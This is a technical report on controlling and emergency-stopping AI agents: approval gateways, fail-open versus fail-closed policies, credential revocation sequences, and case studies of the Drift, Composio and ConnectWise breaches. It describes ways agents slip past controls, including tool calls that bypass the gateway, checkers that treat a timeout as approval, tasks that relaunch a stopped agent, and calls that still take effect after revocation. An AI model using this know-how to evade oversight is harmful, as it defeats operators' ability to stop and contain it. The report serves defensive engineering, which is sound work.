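
- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It never releases a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
- It releases each action only once.
- After someone cancels a run, it refuses everything else from that run and drops any actions it was holding.

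A hold delays only the held action, so the agent can keep reading catalogs while a payment waits. SoundGate recognizes a repeated action by the name the agent's program gives it. If the program names a payment after its invoice number, a second attempt has the same name and SoundGate refuses it, but if the program invents a new name for each attempt, the agent could pay twice.

Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, and no action went through during a pause. To check that SoundGate didn't block legitimate work, Khan also ran 20 customer-service conversations, and it released all 20 changes the agent made. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per change, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Saving each decision to disk, so that a crash can't erase it, takes about 7 to 11 milliseconds. Either delay is trivial for an agent that pays invoices.

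SoundGate doesn't hold credentials. It replies to the agent's program, which carries out the action itself, so SoundGate depends on the program to ask and to state correctly whether the action needs approval. The purchasing firm should combine SoundGate's four rules with a gateway that holds the credentials and independently determines which actions need approval. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that makes this determination and stores its policy on a machine where the agent can't read or change it.

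Neither program can stop a supplier from collecting a payment that the card company has already approved, because only the request for approval passes through the gateway.

### Where actions bypass the gateway

All of this depends on every action passing through the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent programs whose built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web were still switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools, and the gateway never received a request.

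**Direct network routes.** The firm can configure the operating system so that the agent's program can connect only to the gateway. A tool that a developer forgot to route through the gateway then fails the first time it tries to reach a vendor, instead of working normally and going unnoticed. Khan tested this successfully with five of the six frameworks, but only on Linux. Actions that work through shared files need further restrictions. Hartman also recommends checking vendors' logs for requests that didn't come from the gateway, since an agent might reach a vendor through an address the firm allows.

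**Keys copied elsewhere.** *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found keys in startup scripts, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. If a copy of the card key remains in such a file, any program that reads the file can use the key to pay without going through the gateway. When the firm moves its keys into the gateway, it should replace each one and cancel the original so that forgotten copies stop working.

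A firm can't put its own gateway in front of agents that run inside a vendor's product, because those agents use the vendor's internal connections. Some vendors offer a partial substitute. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building agents, can call an outside checker every time an agent intends to use a tool. Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reported when the feature appeared that if the checker didn't respond within one second, the agent treated this as approval. More recent documentation from the security company Pangea describes an error setting that determines what the agent does when the checker doesn't respond. A firm that relies on this feature should test that setting by switching its checker off.

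The gateway can check the purchasing agent's request to create a repeat order, but the vendor's ticketing system then places each order without contacting the gateway. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations like these can still run after their approval has ended. The firm could keep the schedule on its own server and have the agent request each order when it is due, so that the gateway checks every order.

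The firm can block only some of the research agent's actions at its gateway. If the agent reaches a supplier's catalog through the gateway, the firm can cut it off there, but if the agent buys a credit report with its own company's account, the purchase doesn't go through the gateway.

### Failing open or failing closed

If the gateway goes down, the agent can't do anything that requires a credential. The firm could leave spare keys with the agent for outages, but the agent could then use them at any time.

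There is more of a choice when the gateway is running but can't reach the record of stops and spending. Whether it should then fail open or fail closed depends on the action:

| Action | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | Refuse | A late payment usually costs less than a wrong one |
| Buying computing capacity | Refuse | Charges could grow until someone notices |
| Switching off a cloud machine the agent started | Allow | Refusing would keep the charges running, and staff can switch it back on |
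| Emailing a supplier | Hold, then check again before sending | Nobody can unsend an email, but most can wait |
| Reading a customer's order history | Refuse | The firm can't undo a leak |
| Reading a supplier's public catalog | Allow | The information is already public |
| Giving the research agent a new task | Refuse | The firm can't quickly withdraw permission from another company |
| Scheduled repeat order | No choice | The ticketing system doesn't contact the gateway |

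If the record is unavailable for 30 minutes, a gateway that fails open could let a faulty agent that pays an invoice every ten seconds make 180 payments. A gateway that fails closed would block those payments but delay legitimate ones by up to half an hour.

Under Hartman's stricter draft, the gateway would refuse even the catalog request if it couldn't check its policy. It would let low-risk, preauthorized actions continue only when the approval service alone is down. A single rule is easier to apply correctly. But Hartman also warns that pressure to keep working leads organizations to create undocumented ways around their controls, and refusing harmless requests adds to that pressure. The firm should therefore allow the two exceptions in the table and keep the list short.

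Hartman proposes an emergency override that two people must authorize. It expires after 30 minutes by default. The system logs each use, and staff must review it afterward. An employee could use the override to pay an urgent invoice without giving the agent general permission to spend.

A system can also fail open by accident. Zhan and colleagues note that in CrewAI, some errors in the check before a tool call let the call proceed. SoundGate's connection to the agent refuses the action if SoundGate doesn't respond. Khan confirmed this by shutting SoundGate down mid-session. After a restart, SoundGate still refused to repeat an action it had released before the shutdown. The firm should run the same test on its own gateway.

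### One gateway as a target

The main objection to this design is that it puts every key in one place. If the gateway goes down, all the agents that use it stop, and a successful attacker may gain access to every vendor at once. Hartman calls the part that handles credentials "the highest-value target in the architecture".

Attackers have already breached similar systems. In March 2026, they added a credential-stealing program to LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach AI models. Kodathala cites an estimate of about 47,000 downloads in the three hours the altered versions were available. According to Hartman, the wider campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Composio, which stores credentials for its customers' agents, had a breach in May (Composio, 2026).

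However, the keys have to be stored somewhere. Without a gateway, the purchasing agent's keys are all on the server that runs the agent, which reads emails and web pages from strangers. Moving them to a gateway machine that does less and has fewer users is an improvement. The objection is stronger for a company with 50 agents, because its gateway would bring together keys that were previously on separate machines.

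One reply is to separate the stored credentials from the power to decrypt them. Posta compares three arrangements by asking how much an attacker could read after taking over the program that stores the credentials:

| Where the decryption key is | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|
| In the same computing cluster as the stored credentials | Everything, even after leaving the system |
| In a separate key service that decrypts on request | Everything while the attacker stays connected, but the service logs each request and staff can cut off access |
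| In a separate key service that also needs approval for each request from another program, the broker | Only credentials the broker approves, unless the attacker takes over the broker too |

The third arrangement gives the best protection but adds delay and another program to secure. The broker also checks the login of the user behind each request, which may be difficult when an agent places orders overnight. For a firm with one purchasing agent, a separate key service with alerts for unusual activity is probably enough.

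If another company runs the gateway, the customer can keep the encryption keys. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* describes an optional setup where only a proxy in the customer's cloud handles unencrypted credentials. Composio promises that if the customer revokes the master key, "every credential goes dead immediately". Revoking the key should stop every agent that depends on the stored credentials, including those working properly. But the tokens that vendors issued remain valid, so a thief who had already copied one could keep using it.

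The firm can also run identical copies of the gateway to protect against outages. In a single trial on one machine, Khan ran three copies of SoundGate and shut down the one in charge. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action released before the failure. With a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds, each decision took about 21 milliseconds. Identical copies don't make the keys less likely to be stolen, though, because every copy needs access to them.

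Splitting the keys between gateways limits what a thief can take. The purchasing firm could use one gateway for the card and cloud account and another for email and the customer database. Someone who broke into the email gateway couldn't spend money. A stop order would have to reach both gateways, but the firm owns both and can send the orders together. Both could fail at once if they run the same faulty software.

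None of these measures would fully contain an attacker who controls the payment gateway, because that attacker could send payments through it without seeing the card key. Kodathala acknowledges that a compromised gateway machine defeats the design. The firm would then have to cancel the key at the card company, so its revocation controller needs its own credentials, stored outside the gateway.

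## Cutting off an integration in an emergency

If an attacker has broken into the gateway, or copied a key before the firm moved it there, the firm has to cut off access at the vendors. The revocation controller can send many of these commands at once, but some have little effect until others have gone through, and an employee working by hand can carry out only one step at a time. The firm should therefore decide the sequence in advance.

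### Tasks that start when the agent stops

Stopping an agent can set off new activity. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. Staff should disable that task before they stop the agent. If the agent provides a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement should take over first. Lu writes about testing AI systems, but companies also use monitors like this in ordinary operation to restart crashed programs automatically.

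Suppose the ticketing system starts a spare copy of the purchasing agent on a cloud machine whenever the firm's server has sent no signal for five minutes. If an administrator shuts down the agent at 10:00, the spare copy starts at 10:05. The firm's inventory should list every such task so that staff can disable them in a minute. If staff can't quickly check for these tasks and the agent is spending money, they can cancel its card key first. This doesn't start the spare copy, because the agent keeps running and sending its signal.

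### Seven steps in order

1. Block relaunch and new tokens. Staff end the agent's program, switch off anything that would restart it, and block the agent at the identity provider. Otherwise it could get a new credential moments after someone revokes the old one.
2. Cut off the actions that do the most harm, such as payments and deletions. The later steps take time, and the agent could keep doing damage in the meantime.
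3. Revoke refresh tokens, then access tokens. In the reverse order, the agent could renew its access between the two.
4. Rotate static keys. This is slower than revoking a token because every other program that uses the key needs the new one.
5. Disable scheduled jobs. A job normally runs at a known time, so staff can see how long it can wait. A payment due in the next few minutes belongs in step two.
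6. Notify other owners, including companies that hold permissions the firm can't withdraw. A notice stops nothing until the recipient acts on it, but a second employee should phone any slow vendor at the very beginning.
7. Preserve the logs. Staff need them to find out what the agent did, but copying a log doesn't stop anything.

Staff can swap the first two steps. The card key doesn't depend on the identity provider, so an agent with that key can keep paying invoices throughout step one. If step one takes more than a minute or so, staff should cancel the card key first.

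Even step two can come too late. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who used two software accounts in a victim's cloud environment. The attacker explored with one for about 15.5 hours and used the other to make more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, deleting most of the ones targeted. Resource locks and deletion protection blocked some of the attacker's operations. These work even if nobody has noticed the attack, so the firm should set them up beforehand.

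ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) shows why key rotation comes after the quicker steps. In November a flaw in a Microsoft service might have exposed keys belonging to ConnectWise, which sells software to outside IT firms. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the fix didn't invalidate any keys that had already leaked. ConnectWise found no sign of misuse but replaced the keys as a precaution. Its partners' billing and reporting programs then couldn't connect until someone installed the new keys.

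Advice differs on when to preserve logs. After an earlier breach at ConnectWise, Microsoft advised affected organizations to preserve them before making changes, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026). ConnectWise told them to save evidence promptly but not to delay urgent containment to wait for exports. ConnectWise's advice is better while an agent is still acting, provided that staff disable accounts and apps instead of deleting them. Microsoft's Entra normally keeps sign-in and audit records for seven days on its free plan and 30 days on its main paid plans, so staff can export them an hour later but shouldn't wait two weeks.

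### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft's Drift is a sales chat product that customers connect to other software. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reconstructs how an attacker used stolen Drift OAuth tokens.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 8 | The attacker begins exporting data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
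| August 9 | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, using tokens from a separate integration called Drift Email |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's Salesforce integration; Salesforce removes Drift from its app marketplace |
| August 26 | Google publishes an advisory that repeats Salesloft's assurance that customers who don't use the Salesforce integration are unaffected |
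| August 28 | Google confirms the theft of Drift Email tokens, and announces that it has revoked them and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace |

The revocation on August 20 was effective within Salesforce because it covered every customer at once, without waiting for thousands of administrators to remove the app. But Salesforce couldn't revoke tokens that Google had issued, and the Drift Email tokens may have worked for up to eight more days. The only email access that Google dated was on August 9, before either revocation, so there is no evidence that the delay led to more theft.

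No emergency stop covered everything Drift held. The investigators initially had reason to think that the problem was limited to one integration, and Google did not advise customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised until August 28. A firm in this position should first revoke everything the supplier holds, then restore the integrations that turn out to be safe.

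The attacker had searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials, which kept working after the Drift tokens were revoked. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to search their own records for such credentials and replace any they found, which neither Salesforce nor Google could do for them. The attacker had deleted some traces of the searches, but the logs survived.

The cutoff also took Drift away from people who used it for legitimate sales work. Eighteen days after the first revocation, on September 7, Salesforce (2025) announced that Drift would remain disabled until further notice.

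### Composio, May 2026

Composio stores credentials for its customers' agents. It reports that an attacker broke into an internal AI tool that monitored its connections to products such as GitHub and Gmail, then used the tool to reach the systems that repair those connections. The attacker could eventually run code in the environment where Composio carries out agents' requests. The known leak affected 5,001 GitHub connections and a few dozen others, or about 0.3% of active connections.

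The timeline below also draws on Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026). Hyperagent runs AI agents and used Composio to connect them to other companies' software. Times are in US Pacific time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 21 | Composio discloses the breach and tells Hyperagent that it affected some of its customers' GitHub tokens |
| May 22 | Hyperagent warns those customers |
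| May 23, 06:50 | Composio announces that it is revoking potentially compromised API keys |
| May 23, 13:19 | Composio publishes advice on revoking the accounts that users had connected |
| May 23 | Hyperagent finds more unusual activity and disables all its Composio integrations |
| May 23, 23:00 | Composio begins deleting every API key created before 23:00 the previous day |
| May 24 | Composio publishes a list of outside products where it has revoked access |
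| May 25 | Composio announces that it has alerted outside providers to credentials that may have leaked |

Composio could directly revoke the keys that customers used to access Composio itself, and it revoked 5,241 of them because they were in a temporary store that the attacker had probably reached. It also asked outside providers to revoke their OAuth tokens across about 100 products. But many users had given Composio API keys from other services, such as Telegram, and for most of these services only the user could cancel the key. Composio therefore asked its customers to ask their own users to cancel these keys, and contacted more than 50 providers in case they could cancel some themselves.

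Some OAuth tokens were also hard to revoke. For certain apps that a company's administrator had approved, Google refused Composio's revocation request and continued to accept the token, so the administrator had to remove the app in Google's console. Users could easily overlook a token that still worked, because deleting a connection in Composio didn't necessarily invalidate the token behind it. Composio advised users to rotate credentials rather than only delete connections.

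Hyperagent gave users the same warning about its own settings page, where disconnecting an account removed Hyperagent's copy of the credential but didn't withdraw access at the provider. It also checked for itself that the OAuth tokens Composio reported as revoked no longer worked, which is better evidence than Composio's report alone.

Mintlify, a documentation company that also used Composio, said it had revoked its own credentials and "attempted" to revoke its customers'. Its GitHub and GitLab connections were never at risk because it handled them without Composio.

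The emergency measures also interrupted uncompromised agents. Customers that hadn't replaced their Composio keys by the May 23 deadline lost service. Composio also restricted existing keys to network addresses each customer had used in the previous two weeks, which blocked some legitimate customers whose addresses had changed. Hyperagent's users lost all their Composio integrations, and Mintlify ended its integration with Composio.

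### ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026

ConnectWise's Cloud Backup copies a company's email and files from Microsoft 365 so that it can restore them after an accident or attack. Each customer's administrator approves the app in the customer's Microsoft account, or tenant. One ConnectWise credential worked in every tenant that had approved the app, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) had already warned of a similar problem at another supplier of Microsoft 365 backups.

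| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 14 | ConnectWise discovers a problem, according to its own account |
| October 15, 06:13–08:34 | Attackers use the stolen credential to sign in to customers' tenants, a few seconds apart |
| October 16, 17:47 | ConnectWise publishes its first notice and reports that containment measures are in place |
| October 17, 05:01 | ConnectWise announces that it is shutting off Cloud Backup's access |
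| October 17, 07:00 | ConnectWise disables seven application identities, the accounts its software uses in customers' tenants |
| October 18, 01:00 | ConnectWise warns that tokens already issued may still work |
| October 28 | Backups begin to resume for customers that approve a new app |
| November 19 | ConnectWise finishes restoring the service |

The seven identities were disabled almost 49 hours after the main wave of sign-ins began. At one point the attackers made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) dates ConnectWise's first detection to October 15. If ConnectWise's earlier date is right, the company already knew something was wrong when the main wave began.

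Disabling the identities blocked new sign-ins through those apps in every tenant, but didn't undo changes the attackers had already made. In one tenant, hours before the main wave, the attackers had used a ConnectWise app's own access to make it a global administrator. Within about five minutes, they used it to add new credentials to two unrelated apps, one of them a Huntress security product. These credentials would have worked until 2028, regardless of what ConnectWise did to its own apps. Huntress found and removed the rogue credential, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

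ConnectWise couldn't read its customers' logs, so it couldn't find out how many other tenants contained something similar. Microsoft found attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants and changes to credentials or privileges in several of them. Huntress confirmed unauthorized access to 162 tenants, and later found nearly 1,000 with sign-in attempts from the attackers' address, more than 300 of them successful. None of these figures is a count of tenants where the attackers left a way back in.

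Each tenant's administrator therefore had to search for it. ConnectWise told them to review several things, including new credentials, administrator roles, consent grants and mail-forwarding rules. Many customers had bought the service through an outside IT firm or a reseller, so ConnectWise also asked those companies to make sure the instructions reached the right person. An IT firm had to review a separate tenant for each client.

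Some of the attackers' other attempts failed without anyone reacting. iTnews reports that they tried to enter 16 tenants in fields such as national security and critical minerals, but most of these didn't use ConnectWise, so there was no app to exploit. Removing an unused integration is an easy precaution. In its instructions, ConnectWise told customers to check for dormant connections under the product's former name, SkyKick.

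Stopping Cloud Backup prevented customers from making new backups or restoring old ones for at least 11 days. ConnectWise also suspended its security monitoring product as a precaution, when customers might have wanted it most. The stored backups appear to have been safe, but customers' backup histories have a permanent gap. Before backups could resume, each tenant had to approve a new app, which uses short-lived tokens instead of a stored secret, the type of credential the attackers had used.

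### What carries over to a misbehaving agent

In all three incidents, attackers stole credentials. Those who attacked ConnectWise used AI agents to work faster, and the intruder at Composio took over an internal AI tool, but neither case involved a customer's agent going wrong by itself.

Some of the steps achieve less against a thief than against a malfunctioning agent. A malfunctioning agent usually runs on its owner's server, so ending its program in step one stops much of the problem. That doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's token to another machine. A thief is also more likely to plant a hidden credential, so after a suspected hijacking the firm should search as widely as ConnectWise's customers had to. After a simple mistake, such as an order for 400 monitors, it can probably limit its search to keys and jobs that the agent created.

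Revocation has the same limits whether a thief or a faulty agent is using the token. If a token would keep working for a thief after being revoked, it would keep working for a faulty agent too. In either case, the same companies would have to act, and stopping a shared integration would interrupt work that was running properly.

### The purchasing agent's emergency stop

Suppose someone has hijacked the purchasing agent and may have copied its credentials. The firm hasn't finished its gateway, and its revocation controller is down, so an administrator follows the steps by hand. The vendors' delays are the same invented figures as before.

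| Time | Action | When the access ends |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | Staff receive an alert about payments to an unfamiliar supplier | |
| 10:00 | The office manager orders a full stop; a colleague phones the company behind the research agent | 15:00, if the company acts by 14:00 |
| 10:01 | Check: the administrator disables the task that would start a spare copy | |
| 10:02 | Step 1: ends the agent's program and blocks the agent at the identity provider, which also provides its email | Email: 11:02, when the last access token expires |
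| 10:03 | Step 2: cancels the card key, then removes the cloud role's permissions at 10:04 | Card: 10:13; cloud: 10:09 |
| 10:05 | Step 3: withdraws the database grant and what remains of the email grant | Database: 10:10; email: still 11:02 |
| 10:06 | Step 4: starts replacing a parcel-tracking key that was also on the agent's server | 10:21, when the administrator cancels the old key |
| 10:21 | Step 5: deletes the repeat order | 10:36, for an order already in the queue |
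| 10:25 | Step 6: tells the card company, suppliers and remaining vendors | |
| 10:40 | Step 7: exports the logs | |

The agent's total exposure window is still 310 minutes because of the research agent. The colleague kept it from being longer by phoning that company at 10:00. If the colleague had waited until step six to call, the research agent might have kept its access until 15:25.

The order in which keys are cancelled affects how long a thief can use the card. A thief who pays one invoice every ten seconds could continue until 10:13. If a second administrator had cancelled the card key at 10:00, payments would have stopped at 10:10 and the thief would have made 18 fewer. The firm should therefore give two people access to the card account, even if one of them rarely needs it.

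The email token is the main remaining risk within the firm's own systems. Until 11:02 a thief could email suppliers from a genuine address, perhaps to change a delivery address or ask for a refund. Staff should phone the largest suppliers before they start on the parcel-tracking key, which can't spend money or send messages. Meanwhile, the office manager can buy anything urgent with a separate card.

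### Rehearsing the stop

The firm could learn much of this from a rehearsal instead of an attack. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*, a commentary on the ConnectWise breach, proposes three tests that buyers of software should require:

- Reachability: does the customer know what each integration can reach, and who can suspend it at any hour?
- Residual access: after someone disconnects the supplier, do existing tokens, new credentials or administrator roles still work?
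- Safe restoration: can the service return with only the permissions it needs, and complete a real task?

The first test needs no technical preparation. One evening, without warning, the office manager can announce an imaginary hijacking and time how long it takes to reach someone who can cancel the card key. The rehearsal should assume that the usual administrator is on a plane. It should also include the decision to stop the agent, because the firm can't start any of the seven steps until someone with that authority gives the order.

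For the second test, the firm can take the earlier trial, which used a spare email token, and repeat it with every vendor that permits it. A practice copy of the agent, with a spending limit of a few dollars, sends harmless requests to all the systems while staff carry out the steps. The firm can then replace the estimated exposure windows in its plan with the measured ones. The practice agent needs its own keys and cloud role, or the rehearsal could stop the real agent.

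Whoever designs the rehearsal should hide a few things for the others to find, such as a scheduled job missing from the inventory, a task that starts when the practice agent goes silent, or a second key on an unrelated app, as in the ConnectWise breach. If the staff revoke every listed token but miss the hidden key, the firm learns that its plan would fail against a thief.

Restoring the agent takes practice too. Staff should issue new credentials, reconnect one system at a time and have the agent complete a small purchase before they restore its normal limit. ConnectWise warned its customers that approving the new app didn't prove that backups were running, and told them to check that a new backup had finished. The firm should also count the orders the rehearsal delayed. This gives it a realistic estimate of how many orders a false alarm would delay, which the office manager will need when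 deciding whether to stop the real agent.

Some vendors won't take part in a rehearsal. The firm can still phone the research agent's company during one, explain that it is a drill, and ask who would handle a real request at that hour. If nobody knows, the firm should ask for a named contact and an emergency number before sending the company more work. Rehearsing twice a year, and whenever the firm adds a vendor, is probably enough for an agent that buys office supplies.

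## Confirming that the agent can no longer act

When the firm's revocation controller stopped the purchasing agent, it listed five of the six systems as confirmed by 15:00, based on the vendors' records and their known delays. Nobody had tried to use the old permissions or checked whether any payments or emails had gone out since. A vendor's records can be accurate while one of its servers still accepts the agent's requests.

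### Six stages of a revocation

Liu and colleagues, whose Keycloak experiments came up earlier, divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sender puts a signed notice in its outgoing queue.
- **C2:** The receiving company acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiver checks the notice and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway that could accept the permission stores an instruction to refuse it and returns a receipt.
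- **C5:** No protected action through any of those gateways takes effect during a stated period.

Under this definition, a revocation is complete only when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has returned a receipt, and no effect has occurred during the period. C1 to C3 are only signs of progress. The evidence for C5 must come from the place where the effect would appear, such as an inbox or a bank statement, because a gateway's report could be wrong.

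Most success messages the firm receives are evidence only of the early stages. A 200 response to an OAuth revocation request is evidence of C0 at most, and a 202 response acknowledging a shared signal is evidence of C3 at most.

Liu and colleagues prove that no program can reliably recognize a complete revocation from evidence that ends at C3. Suppose two revocations leave identical records up to that stage. In the first, the receiver passes the notice to all its gateways, and they refuse every call. In the second, the notice never reaches one gateway, which keeps accepting the permission, and one call takes effect. A program that reads only these records must give the same answer both times. If it answers "complete", it is wrong about the second revocation. If it gives any other answer, it fails to recognize that the first succeeded. The firm therefore needs evidence from the later stages,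 or a guarantee about the gateways, for example that they refuse all calls when they lose contact with the receiver.

### A revocation that arrives and does nothing

Liu and colleagues produced the second case on 16 machines rented from AWS. Two receivers each passed revocations to four of the eight gateways. A network rule blocked only the second receiver's messages to its gateways, so that receiver could still receive and acknowledge notices, and calls could still reach the gateways. After each revocation, the researchers sent 225 calls that would each create a file or add a database row, then counted the files and rows directly.

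With normal delivery, none of the 225 calls took effect. With the rule in place, 112 did, although the second receiver had acknowledged and stored the notice. After the researchers removed the rule, the notice reached the remaining gateways and again no calls took effect. They ran this sequence 30 times, then 30 more times on a fresh set of machines, and got the same counts every time.

The 112 calls that went through were all the calls the researchers had assigned to the gateways they planned to cut off, so the figure doesn't measure how often revocations fail. Nobody has measured how often this kind of break happens in commercial products. The experiment does show that an acknowledgement can be genuine while half of the system behind it fails to apply the revocation.

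Those calls came from a fixed list. In another experiment, an existing test agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, chose its own calls while working on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its permission after its first call, before it received the result. In 20 runs with normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls. The gateway refused them all and nothing changed. In 20 runs with interrupted delivery, it made 344 more calls. All of them went through and produced 145 effects.

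The two call totals shouldn't be read as a rate, because the agent could react to a refusal by retrying, changing its plan or giving up. In five of the 40 runs it made no further call. Across those 40 runs and another 20 without a revocation, it completed only four of 60 tasks correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model and ten tasks, and that they wrote the main experiment's gateways themselves.

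They also built a monitor that checks for all the required evidence, and compared it with simpler rules in eight scenarios, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as proof wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that accepted receipts from every gateway wrongly passed five: in one the observation period hadn't ended, in another the evidence about effects was missing, and in three an action had been allowed or had taken effect. The monitor made no mistakes, which is unsurprising because the researchers had designed the scenarios to test it. It has one rule worth copying: if an effect occurs after the revocation, a late receipt can't change the result to "complete".

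### Work that has already left the agent

Even if every gateway refuses new calls, work that the agent started earlier may still be in progress. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorts the effects of one agent's tools into ten kinds and finds that six would outlast a complete reset of the agent's memory: changes to a code repository, changes to an outside service, publications, delivered messages, scheduled activations and other agents it had started. The inventory covers a single agent in a single session, and another analyst might classify some tools differently. The purchasing agent could leave behind at least four of these six kinds of effect.

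Cancelling such work doesn't always end it. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents' tasks across different machines, reports tests of a job meant to make 12 entries in a log. The researchers requested cancellation after the third entry. Programs that checked for cancellation before each entry stopped there, but those that didn't check made all 12, including eight or nine after the system had responded to the cancellation. Zhan and colleagues note that A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, also guarantees only an attempt to cancel.

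In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested widely used business software for similar gaps by letting work pass its permission check, pausing it, changing the permission or clearing the queue, waiting for a sign of success, and then releasing the work.

| Software | Sign of success | What the paused work did |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines | It refused a new request that relied on the deleted permission | Saved its data in 30 of 30 trials |
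| NATS, which passes messages between programs | Its counts of stored and pending messages were zero | Produced a new record in 30 of 30 trials |
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | It reported that it had deleted the permission | Wrote its data in 10 of 10 trials |

Waiting until every Kafka server had applied the deletion wasn't enough either, because a request that had already passed its check could still write data. The NATS counts were correct but covered only the queue, and another program had already collected the message. The purchasing firm could have the same problem if its ticketing system showed no pending orders while a worker program was placing one.

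These products worked as designed. For example, NATS doesn't guarantee that emptying a queue will recall a message it has already delivered. Santos-Grueiro chose the cases to show different ways that work can continue after permission ends, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Vendors can close such gaps by checking the permission again just before the effect, tying an approval to one exact action, or waiting for work already in progress before reporting success. In the tests, each remedy stopped the unwanted effects it targeted and let legitimate work finish. Santos-Grueiro built a version of Kafka that waits. It typically reported success about 19 milliseconds after the deletion if the servers' records were up to date, but it reduced the amount of data Kafka could handle by 15–19%. A customer can't add this wait from outside, but can ask the vendor whether a success message covers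 requests already in progress.

### Accounting for everything the old permission started

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing that a withdrawn authorization can no longer cause anything new. They call this state "quiescence". It doesn't require every program to stop, since some of the work may have another valid authorization. For the purchasing agent, the protocol would work like this:

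1. **Retire the old authority.** A central record marks the office manager's authorization as withdrawn. From then on, nobody can issue new permissions based on it. The same step fixes the list of systems to check and of handovers still in transit. Work already under way can continue for now.
2. **Find what depends on it.** This includes queued messages, reservations, scheduled jobs and any credentials derived from the original one. Work with another sufficient authorization can continue after an explicit switch to it.
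3. **Place a barrier at each system.** Each system then refuses any new action that relies on the old authority. If it accepted an action before the barrier, it issues a receipt that identifies the action and its position in the system's log. The order of entries in that log settles which came first, so the systems' clocks don't have to agree.
4. **Account for every handover.** Each task or message that one system passed to another has a unique identifier. The receiving system must have accepted it, refused it at the barrier, or let it expire under an enforced deadline. If the system accepted it, the resulting work also has to be accounted for.
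5. **Combine the evidence.** Each system signs a report, and a separate program checks that the reports refer to the same revocation and cover the whole list.

The fourth step prevents a mistake that separate checks can't catch. The email system can correctly report that its outgoing queue is empty, and the ticketing system can correctly report that no orders have arrived, while an order is traveling between the two systems. Comparing the number of messages sent and received wouldn't be reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

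The protocol then returns one of three results:

- **Quiescent:** The evidence is complete, and the old authority can't cause another protected effect in the listed systems.
- **Not quiescent:** The evidence identifies something still active, such as an open task, or shows that a system accepted an action after its barrier.
- **Indeterminate:** There is no known active work, but some evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory.

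If one system has active work and another sends no report, the result is "not quiescent", so that staff still see the known problem. A "not quiescent" result gives staff something specific to shut down, while an "indeterminate" result requires them to get more evidence or isolate the system. Neither result becomes "quiescent" just because time passes.

### Why some systems can never pass

Suppose the company behind the research agent can't place a barrier, enforce an expiry time, provide a final receipt or reliably answer queries about remaining work. The firm would then see the same evidence today whether no work remains or one delayed task still has the firm's permission and will use it on Friday. A test that returned "quiescent" would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe answer is "indeterminate".

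Waiting until Saturday wouldn't confirm that the agent can no longer act, because another task could be due on Sunday. A signed letter wouldn't confirm it either if the company has no way to check, because the signature would prove who made the statement but not that it was true. An enforced expiry time could help if it also covered any credentials and tasks derived from the original permission.

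### What 17 tests can show

Zhu and Wang ran 17 tests of their software, and all produced the outcomes registered in advance. The five mentioned earlier showed that an already scheduled action went through unless the receiving system had a barrier. In two more, the barrier still blocked the action after a restart and when another program was using an outdated copy of the record.

Of the 17 tests, six ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The indeterminate cases involved a missing barrier and a system that provided no usable evidence. Two of the other six tests were the runs in which the controller only cancelled the task, and four checked that the software handled invalid or repeated steps correctly. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

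The tests show that a program can carry out the protocol and distinguish missing evidence from success. There are too few of them to reveal much about rare faults. Zhu and Wang chose the 17 cases to cover particular rules, and even 17 cases picked at random would have about a 42% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 20. The tests also can't show whether a real card company could supply the required evidence.

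The broader claim rests on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the list of systems is complete and that every protected action must pass a barrier. If the firm forgot to list a system, the software could return "quiescent" while the agent was still acting there.

### A test plan

The firm's vendors don't provide signed reports like these, but the firm can test whether the old permissions still work. Lu recommends an independent verifier whose criteria and records are protected from both the agent and the software that carries out the stop. At the firm, this could be an employee who wasn't involved in stopping the agent. The tests should begin after the stop orders go out so they don't delay the stop.

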